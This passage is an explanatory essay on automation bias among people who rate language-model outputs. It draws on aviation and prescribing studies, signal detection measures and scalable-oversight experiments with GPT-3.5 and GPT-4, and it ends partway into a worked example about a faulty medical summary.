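# Automation bias in people who rate language-model outputs: which findings from aviation and clinical decision support carry over

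## What automation bias is and what raters of model outputs do

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the lack of an alert, instead of checking the available evidence. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s in pilots, whose flight computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault detection. Medical researchers later looked for it in clinicians who use software that suggests diagnoses or warns of dangerous prescriptions. Raters are a newer group who do similar work, judging the quality or correctness of text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. How far the older findings apply to raters depends on exactly what the bias is and what raters do.

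Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, described people who use a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for attentively gathering and weighing information themselves. This heuristic, or mental shortcut, usually works because the aid (the automated system that advises or alerts a person) is right most of the time. When the aid is wrong, the shortcut can produce two kinds of error. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for both in 120 medical students using a simulated prescribing system. Each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In the faulty version, the system gave no alert about that drug and warned against a safe one. A student who prescribed the dangerous drug because no alert appeared made an omission error. A student who withheld the safe drug because of the false warning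 made a commission error, which means following wrong advice although contrary evidence is available. Here, the evidence was in a drug reference that students could open directly from the alert.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more widely, for any tendency to rely too much on an automated system. One of its cases is the UK Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because managers believed a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "overreliance" for accepting a wrong output or delegating what one should not, and treats automation bias as one possible cause. This distinction is useful for raters. Someone who reads a wrong answer closely, looks up two of its claims and still approves it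 has made a mistake despite checking. The mistake is automation bias in the narrower sense only if the rater approved the answer because a machine produced or endorsed it.

Nobody can directly observe automation bias in the narrower sense, and records of what a person opened or looked at help only partly. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people made commission errors after viewing all the information they needed, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing".

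### Four neighbours

Complacency is too little monitoring of a system that usually works. For example, a clinician whose software has been right all week might stop checking its readings at the end of a busy shift. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system is reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and in the last hours of a shift. Complacency concerns attention over a period of time, while automation bias appears in a particular decision, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats them as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

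Anchoring can occur without a machine or advice. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A rater who sees that a model gave an essay 4 out of 5 and then gives it a similar score may be anchoring on the number or deferring to the model. An experimenter could separate the two by showing other raters the same 4 and telling them it was drawn at random.

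*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a person's own existing beliefs. It describes an experiment by Peter Wason in which people had to discover the rule behind number triplets such as 2-4-6. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tested only triplets that fit their guess. Every test came back positive, so they could not find out that the rule was, say, any three increasing numbers. Automation bias can contribute to confirmation bias when a rater adopts a machine's verdict and then looks for evidence to support it.

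Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen a statistical forecasting method make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the method outperform the human. They lost more confidence in the algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake. Raters can therefore err by accepting too much or by rejecting too much, and overcorrecting the first error can cause the second.

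### From cockpits to clinics

The term "automation bias" came out of a collaboration between Linda Skitka's group at the University of Illinois and Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center. Airlines and regulators had pushed for automation in the cockpit because they traced many accidents to human error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a series of studies for NASA that included simulated flights, describes the suspicion behind the work that aids meant to reduce human error might also create new kinds of it.

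Researchers next looked for automation bias in clinical decision support, the software that advises doctors and nurses. Lyell and colleagues recount that by the time of the prescribing experiment, a small number of medical studies had found omission errors in computer-aided reading of mammograms and commission errors in computer-interpreted heart traces, though most research still came from aviation and process control. The evidence on language models is more recent. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias in diagnosis while using a language model. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that none of the studies it found had directly tested the common worry that fluent, assured prose makes the bias stronger.

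Much of the older research concerns moderators. The psychologists Baron and Kenny define a moderator as a variable that changes the direction or strength of the relation between two others. For automation bias, those two are the presence of a faulty aid and the number of errors people make. Suppose that people miss 20% of problems without an aid and 40% with a faulty one, and that when tired they miss 30% and 50%. Tiredness makes them worse, but the aid still adds 20 points, so tiredness is not a moderator of the bias. If tired people instead missed 30% without the aid and 70% with it, the aid would add 40 points, and tiredness would be a moderator. To tell these cases apart, an experiment needs a group that works without the aid. Lyell and colleagues had one, so they could compare each level of task difficulty with and without alerts.

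### What raters do

A rater may score an answer against a rubric, choose the better of two answers, or check a draft for mistakes before someone uses it. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), for example, people scored feedback from human teaching assistants and from a language model on criteria such as acknowledgment and guidance. A rater may also review a label or verdict from another model, often an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs).

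The important distinction is between direct and assisted rating. In direct rating, the rater judges an output without machine advice about it. The five raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) did this, without knowing which model had helped produce a submission or seeing the LLM judge's scores. In assisted rating, the rater sees a model's label, score or critique of the item while judging it.

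Assisted rating is much closer to the old experiments than direct rating is. The medical students had a list of drugs to judge, an aid that issued alerts, and a reference work that could show the alerts to be wrong. An assisted rater has an output to judge, a verdict from an LLM judge, and whatever sources could show the verdict to be wrong. In both cases, an experimenter can remove the machine's advice, leave everything else in place and measure the difference. This isn't possible in direct rating, because the machine's only contribution is the output being judged. The nearest substitute is to show the same text to two groups and tell one of them that a person wrote it, which tests the effect of the label more than the effect of the advice.

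The aid that assisted raters use also makes systematic errors, and raters who defer to it reproduce them. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) lists the known tendencies of LLM judges, including higher scores for longer answers, for answers in a certain position and for the judge's own outputs. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, the model scored its own feedback higher than the human raters did, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge gave higher average scores than people did to work from both model families, with 3.85 against 3.52 for GPT and 3.56 against 3.40 for Claude.

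### Four outcomes, two rates

Much of a rater's work is accepting or rejecting outputs, whatever the form of the task. Each output is right or wrong, and the rater accepts or rejects it, so there are four combinations.

| | Output is wrong | Output is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rater rejects | Caught error | False rejection |
| Rater accepts | Missed error | Correct acceptance |

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on uncertain evidence. McMaster's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* introduces it with the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour, whose decision may be a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. For raters, a fault in the output takes the place of the tumour, so rejecting a faulty output is a hit.

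Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate, *C*, is the share of wrong outputs that the rater rejects, and the false-rejection rate, *F*, is the share of right outputs that the rater rejects. Neither depends directly on the model's reliability, *r*, which is the share of all outputs that are right, because *C* is calculated only from wrong outputs and *F* only from right ones. The share of the rater's verdicts that are correct depends on all three and equals (1 − *r*)*C* + *r*(1 − *F*). A rater who accepts everything has *C* = 0 and *F* = 0, so is correct exactly as often as the model is.

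Take 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and three raters.

| Rater | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Correct verdicts | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 74 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Ben | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 86 | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Cleo | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70 | 1.05 | 0.00 |

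Ben gives more correct verdicts than the others, and Ana gives fewer than someone who accepts everything without reading. Yet Ana lets two errors through and Ben lets six. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that accuracy combines how well a person can distinguish two states of the world with how cautiously that person responds. Sensitivity measures the first, and criterion measures the second.

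These measures assume that every output leaves the rater with some degree of suspicion. Suspicion of right outputs follows a bell curve, and suspicion of wrong outputs follows a second bell curve higher on the scale. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the rater rejects. Both calculations convert each rate to a *z* value, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of cases lies. Then *d′* = *z*(*C*) − *z*(*F*), and the criterion is −½[*z*(*C*) + *z*(*F*)], where a positive value means the rater demands more evidence before rejecting. For Ana, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.30) is −0.52, so *d′* is 1.81 using unrounded *z* values. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online tutorial, gives the same figure for these two rates. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have equal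 width, which may not be true of real ratings.

Ana and Ben can tell wrong outputs from right ones equally well, but Ben is more lenient. Cleo catches as many errors as Ben but rejects three times as many good outputs. Ben and Cleo would get identical results in an experiment that showed raters only wrong outputs.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this framework to people who oversee AI. Under the framework, automation bias could take two forms. A reassuring verdict from an LLM judge might make raters demand more evidence before they reject an output, which would lower both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate. Or it might lead raters to stop reading the outputs, which would make them less able to tell good ones from bad. Telling raters to be stricter could correct the first problem but would do little for the second, because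 raters who still don't read would mainly reject more good outputs.

The scheme fits some rating tasks better than others. A five-point score becomes an acceptance or a rejection once someone picks a passing mark. In a choice between two answers, a rater can lean only toward the answer that a judge preferred or that came first, not toward acceptance in general. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that outputs can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes the table's columns hard to label clearly.

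### Why a shared lean matters

Developers use human ratings to train language models and to test the trained models. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare or score outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model until its outputs get higher predicted ratings. If raters lean toward accepting outputs, training rewards some wrong answers, and similar raters will tend to pass them in testing.

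Adding raters does not correct this. Suppose automation bias lowers the catch rate to 0.40 and the false-rejection rate to 0.05. One such rater would pass 88 of the 100 outputs, although only 80 should pass. Three such raters, judging independently and voting by majority, would catch about 35% of the errors instead of 40%, and would pass about 92 outputs. Voting removes scattered mistakes, but it reinforces any verdict that most raters already share. If all three saw the same misleading score from an LLM judge, their verdicts would not be independent.

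High agreement between raters is weak reassurance for the same reason. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 outputs of a language-model application and agreed on 83.3% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was only 0.359. The published figures imply that one person rejected 12 outputs and the other 6, with only 4 in common, so both accepted 46 of the 50 outputs they agreed on. The LLM judge rejected 16 of the 60 outputs and the application's automatic checks failed 20, so both people were more lenient than either. This doesn't show that the people were too lenient, since the automatic checks may have been too strict.

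Human ratings are also the usual standard for evaluating LLM judges. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* defends its judge partly by noting that it agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with one another. This check is reasonable when the raters' errors are unrelated, but when the raters share a bias, a judge with the same bias will score better on it than a stricter judge that is more often right.

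## When accepting a model's answer is an error

Accepting a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that a rater is biased. People learn much of what they know from better-informed sources, such as doctors and auditors, and would make more mistakes if they stopped. Whether accepting an answer is an error depends on how accurate the source is, how accurate the rater would be alone, and what the rater could have checked.

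### When deference is reasonable

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the track-record argument, the philosophical case for deferring to a machine. If a source is reliably more accurate than you on some subject, you will be right most often by always adopting its verdicts, because mixing in your own weaker judgement lowers your accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions and a person on 55%. If the person follows the model on a random three quarters of the questions and their own judgement on the rest, they can expect to score 70%, compared with 75% if they always follow the model.

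Lange accepts that some AI systems deserve this kind of authority but denies that their verdicts should replace a person's own reasons. A system with an excellent record can still miss something the user knows, and users are more likely to assume that it hasn't because of that record. Lange argues that people should defer by default but hold back when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, the system shows systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Assisted raters often have grounds to hold back. For example, a rater who knows that LLM judges favour long answers has a reason to discount a high score for a long answer.

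Many experiments on AI advice count every acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this standard outcome-graded reliance and objects that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. Two loan applications might be identical on paper and get the same recommendation from an AI, and then one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded standard, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nothing distinguished them when the advice was given. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person follows the AI wherever it can be expected to do better than the person would.

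Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, similarly argue that a study can call a decision biased only if it compares that decision with the best one available on the information participants had. The study must also have told participants enough to work out the best decision, including how it would score them. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast has not decided badly if the day stays dry. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flawed human judgement, only 10 met both requirements.

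These arguments concern people who want the right answer. A rater's job is instead to check the model, and a rater who accepts every answer provides no check. If a model is right 98% of the time, such a rater gives the correct verdict on 98% of its outputs but rates all of them as good. A developer could not use these ratings to find out how often the model fails.

### Three baselines

An experiment can compare people who use a faulty aid with any of three baselines, and a shortfall means something different in each case.

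| Baseline | What a score below it means |
|---|---|
| The person alone | The aid made the person less accurate |
| The model alone | The person would have done better by accepting everything |
| The person with an error-free aid | The aid's faults cost accuracy, including on items that the person would have got wrong anyway |

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance by comparison with how people perform without help. Participants checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. People over-rely on the fact-checker if, on the sentences it misjudges, they make more mistakes with its help than without it. This is the closest of the three comparisons to automation bias, because it isolates the harm the aid does.

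A faulty aid looks more harmful when its users are compared with people who have an error-free aid than when they are compared with people working alone. If people get 60% of some difficult items right alone, 90% with a perfect aid and 50% with an aid that is wrong about all of them, the faulty aid's users score 40 points below the perfect aid's users but only 10 points below people working alone. A perfect aid is more useful for measuring how often people reject good advice. Jain and colleagues did not test one, but they did look separately at the sentences that the fact-checker judged correctly. When it was correct about a set of difficult sentences, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, so they still got about one in seven wrong.

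For anyone deciding whether to employ raters at all, the most important baseline is the model working alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, say that a team should at least beat the better of the person's and the AI's solo scores. They also point out that the usual definitions of reliance can contradict each other. If a team beats the person but not the AI, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet most of the team's mistakes turn out to be cases where the person accepted wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

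Their solution separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, because reliance can't be measured when the two agree. Say there are 40 such cases, and an ideal decision-maker with the same information would side with the AI in 30 of them. Someone who also sides with it 30 times, but often in the wrong cases, relies on it the right amount, and all of their loss comes from failing to tell when the AI is wrong.

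### The break-even condition

How good must a rater be to improve on accepting everything? Take questions with two possible answers, so that rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. As before, *r* is the model's reliability. Write *q* for the catch rate and *a* for the share of right answers that the rater accepts, so that 1 − *a* is the false-rejection rate. The rater's accuracy is then *ra* + (1 − *r*)*q*, against *r* for blanket acceptance, so the rater gains only if

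(1 − *r*)*q* > *r*(1 − *a*).

The left side is the share of all questions on which the rater corrects the model, and the right side is the share on which the rater rejects a right answer. At *r* = 0.75, the model gives three right answers for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than 3 times the false-rejection rate. At *r* = 0.98, it must be more than 49 times the false-rejection rate.

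| Model's reliability | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Rater's accuracy | Gain or loss against accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% | 10% | 0.775 | +2.5 points |
| 0.75 | 40% | 15% | 0.738 | −1.3 points |
| 0.98 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.983 | +0.3 points |
| 0.98 | 40% | 5% | 0.939 | −4.1 points |
| 0.98 | 100% | 3% | 0.971 | −0.9 points |

A rater who catches 40% of a model's errors can still give fewer correct verdicts than someone who accepts every answer without reading it. If the model is right 98% of the time, even a rater who catches every error does worse than that person if they also reject 3% of the correct answers. Raters who want as many correct verdicts as possible should therefore demand more evidence before rejecting an answer when errors are rare.

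The condition gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but one is often worse than the other. In the fourth row, out of 1,000 answers, the rater catches 8 errors and rejects 49 right answers. The rater is still worth having if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a false rejection, as it might in a medical setting where a false rejection only means a second look.

With more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't identify the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always recognise when the AI is right, and they solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. One is 80% accurate alone and reaches 82% with the AI, while the other goes from 50% to 55%. The gap between their scores comes entirely from their accuracy without the AI. If the rater has to supply a replacement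 answer, only errors that the rater both catches and corrects count on the left side of the condition.

A rater who falls below break-even overall may still exceed it on some questions. In the fact-checking study, people working alone were right on 75.1% of sentences and the AI on 87.7%. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's votes on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. When the people could see the search results and quotations that the AI had gathered, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Accepting the AI's verdict by default was therefore the wrong policy only for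 the lowest-confidence sentences, about one in seven.

### People questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, tested whether people could do better than accepting every answer a model gave on questions they knew little about. Scalable oversight means supervising a model that may know more than its supervisors. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked without using the web, and then gave a final probability. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's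 four questions.

Participants' accuracy rose from about 0.55 before the conversation to 0.71 after it, significantly below the 0.75 they would have scored by adopting the model's direct answers. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since their confidence in the model's answer rose by 1.51 on the log-odds scale when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would end at 82% in the first case and 69% in the second.

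The published figures also show why participants fell short. Each participant met one wrong answer, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right one, a catch rate of 37.5%. Overall accuracy of 0.71 then implies that they failed to accept about 18% of the model's right answers. To match the model's accuracy at that catch rate, they could have missed only 12.5%. This is Guo and colleagues' contradiction. The conversations moved people towards the model's wrong answers, which looks like over-reliance, yet they would have scored higher by deferring more.

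Not all of the 72 successes came from checking the model's answer. In 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may have just followed it. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from what the model told them, or did both. Most of the others came from luck or mistakes, such as entering the opposite of the intended answer.

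Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for each of the two answers. This made them more sceptical, and they shifted towards the model's answer by an average of 1.07, against 1.60 for the others. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. Their final accuracy was 0.73, against 0.69 for the others, but the overall difference in improvement was not significant. Their stated probabilities were further from the truth, with a Brier score (a measure of error in probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.376 against 0.329. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in the model, which usually helped their scores because the model was right 75% of the time. The same scepticism might improve the score with a less reliable model.

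Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but this had no detectable effect. The incentive was indirect, because the bonus depended on whether another AI could improve its accuracy by imitating their questioning. Being paid is also different from having to justify one's judgement to someone.

### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

Participants in the second study had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each, in similar fields, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave a new probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its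 answer.

The lists of suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 0.73 with them and 0.74 without, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Specialists reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After doing their own research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the study that paid $15 for each correct answer. In the conference version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues quote one participant who found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another could not follow the legal question and leaned towards GPT-4's answer because AI is right "more often than not".

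It can be reasonable to grow more confident in an answer after searching for errors and finding none. Suppose a reader is 75% sure of an answer, and a search would expose 40% of wrong answers without casting doubt on right ones. If the search finds nothing, the reader's confidence should rise to 83%. If the search would expose only 5% of wrong answers, it should rise to 76%. Average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, because it drops to zero whenever a search exposes an error. With the search that exposes 40% of wrong answers, the average would fall from 75% to 50%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests they overestimated what their searches could reveal or discounted the contrary evidence they found.

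Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias triggered by the model's answer. Their design can't show whether it mattered that the answers came from a machine, because no group received the same answers from a person. It does allow a rough comparison with 10 people who saw no AI answers and used only web searches. They averaged 0.73, about the same as the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied far more, and two of them, at 0.90 and 0.88, scored higher than all 106. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered anyone's score, but the 106 scores clustered near 0.75, which is what heavy deference to the model would produce.

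These versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and current models are far more capable. Some participants in the first study succeeded by noticing that GPT-3.5 contradicted itself, a method that Recchia and colleagues expect to work less well on more consistent models. The break-even condition also becomes harder to meet as models become more reliable. People's tendency to treat a failed search as confirmation doesn't depend on the model's age in the same way, but it may be stronger or weaker with newer models.

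### An earlier success, reanalysed

An earlier experiment had seemed more encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words that participants had too little time to read. The experiment was small, with five people and 100 questions per test. The results also exclude one person from each test who had beaten the model without help, because the study was meant to cover people who knew less than the model.

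Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the assistant had helped. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that on MMLU, people who ended with the right answer sent fewer messages, an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. The pattern recurred in a replication with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the exam questions they already knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. This would not have worked on QuALITY, because few people could know anything about a story they hadn't read.

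This policy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and would guess the rest, for an expected score of 55. A model is right on 70, spread evenly over the questions the person knows and doesn't know. If the person answers the 40 and defers to the model on the other 60, the expected score is 82. In terms of the break-even condition, this person catches 40% of the model's errors and rejects none of its right answers. The advantage over the model disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

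The reanalysis weakens the claim that questioning the model made people accurate. It doesn't prove that people followed this policy, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same correlation.

### Hard cases

Fok and Weld give an extreme example of a novice deferring to a model, in which a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI is wrong this time, the outcome-graded standard counts the decision as inappropriate, but it was plainly the right one. Deferring is also not automation bias if the novice had no usable way to check the answer. The participant who couldn't follow the legal question is close to this case, having tried to research it and failed. It would be different if the novice had not opened a reference that was one click away and settled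 the question. A form that allows only "accept" or "reject" doesn't distinguish an uninformed acceptance from a verified one. Jain and colleagues let their raters answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence.

An expert who accepts a model's answer without looking at evidence that was available and that they could have understood is biased in the narrower sense, even when the answer is right. If the model is reliable enough, deferring in this way may still produce more correct verdicts than careful reading would. But it can't improve on the model's accuracy, and it leaves unused any knowledge the expert has that the model might lack. When the model is usually right, an investigator can't detect the habit from accuracy alone and would need to record what the expert opened or plant errors that any attentive expert would catch.

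The hardest raters to classify are those who examine a model's answer and are persuaded by it. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, different groups saw different parts of the same fact-checker's output. On difficult sentences that the fact-checker had misjudged, people who saw only its search results and quotations were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as people without help, at 61.5%. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than people without help. The underlying sources were the same, so the reasoning and verdict must have misled them. A verdict shown with only a confidence score also lowered accuracy, which looks like deference, since people had no argument to be persuaded by. When raters saw the reasoning, some may have deferred to the machine, while others may have believed a bad argument that they would also have believed from a colleague.

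## Errors of omission and errors of commission

Mosier and Skitka define a commission error as following an aid's wrong directive, either without checking it or despite contrary information. They define an omission error as missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Omission errors are harder to demonstrate because people also miss plenty of problems without any aid. A writer who relies on a spelling checker may overlook "form" where "from" belongs, since a correctly spelled word gets no red underline, but many writers would overlook it on paper too. Only a comparison with people who do the same task without the aid can show how many misses the lack of an alert caused.

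### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka ran this comparison with 80 undergraduates, using a computer task that imitated parts of flying an airliner. Half of the students had an aid. Each student completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When their aircraft passed a marker on the map, they had to press the button for that marker's colour. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. The eight flights contained 100 of these events.

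The aid announced events and recommended a response to each. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and recommended the wrong response to six others, so it was 94% reliable by either measure but handled only 88 events properly. Skitka told the students who used the aid that it could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they knew to follow the instruments whenever the two disagreed.

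| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No directives given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. In the discussion, Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but the counts imply about 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports the same percentages, 41% and 3%, from the version that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999.

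Commission errors were even more common. Of the students with the aid, only one followed none of the six wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. Skitka did not compare this with the unaided students' results, because those students had no directives to follow. Subtracting the other results from the unaided students' overall score suggests, roughly, that they got almost all six of these events right.

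Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 that it didn't. At those rates, the aid would no longer improve overall performance once it failed on about one event in five, although people might watch a less reliable aid more closely. A student who followed every recommendation, and did nothing when the aid gave none, would have scored 88. The aided students scored 88.67, so access to instruments that were never wrong gained them less than one correct response per 100 events.

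Oddly, the unaided students missed 3% of the six unannounced events but failed on 18% of the ordinary ones. The scoring may explain some of this gap, because Skitka counted any button press as noticing one of the six events but required the correct button for an ordinary event. The rule for the six events was the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

On average, students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they missed events. They also found the task as difficult as the unaided students did, and tracked the target no better. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). They filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just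 done.

The two errors also respond differently to warnings. In Skitka's second study, training people about both reduced only commission errors.

### Two routes to a commission error

A student who followed a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked at them and trusted the aid more. If people don't look, a designer can put the evidence where they will see it, but a better display will do little for people who already see the evidence and discount it.

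Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The professional pilots had been reminded before flying that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs. Their actions don't show whether they failed to check the other indicators or checked them and still followed the warning.

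Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with three questionnaire studies in which students did not have to check the gauges themselves. Each questionnaire described an emergency in which a computer and some gauges disagreed, and gave both readings and the reliability of each source. Students should still favour the computer if people discount gauges, but not if commission errors come from a failure to look.

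In a study by Skitka, 70 students imagined piloting a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions, which varied the reliability of each source (50%, 80% or 90%) and the distance to the nearest airport. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference. A story about a car losing oil pressure gave an average of −0.01 with 69 students, and one about an overheating nuclear reactor gave 0.04 with 61. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the other information.

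The car and reactor studies also found a preference for action. Some students read that the computer recommended shutting down the reactor while the gauges looked normal, and others read the reverse. Both groups favoured the source that indicated a shutdown, with averages of 0.36 towards the computer in one case and 0.38 towards the gauges in the other. The preference was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car story, it appeared only when the driver could stop in a safe neighbourhood. This makes the flight results harder to interpret, because following the aid's wrong directives always meant taking an action, while following the instruments often meant taking none. Some of the 3.92 errors may therefore reflect a readiness to act more than deference to the aid.

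The questionnaires also made the conflict unusually easy to resolve. Skitka checked that students had understood both recommendations, attached a percentage to each source and gave them no other task. An average near zero can also hide opposite preferences. In the plane study, individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some people regularly favoured the gauges and others the computer. The results are good evidence against a general preference for computers when people know how reliable each source is, but weaker evidence about people who must work out for themselves what the contrary evidence means.

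Raters of text are usually in this second position. A gauge is either in the red zone or not, but a rater may have to interpret a contract or a patient's history to find a contradiction. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, placing the evidence beside a wrong verdict was not enough to protect people, although the scenario studies might have led a designer to expect otherwise.

### A summary with two faults

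Suppose a patient's record lists 3 mg of warfarin a day and an allergy to penicillin. A language model's summary gives the warfarin dose as 5 mg and leaves out the allergy. A rater approves the summary without opening the record, though it would take only one click. Whether the rater's failure to catch each mistake is an error of omission or of commission depends on what other machine advice the rater had.

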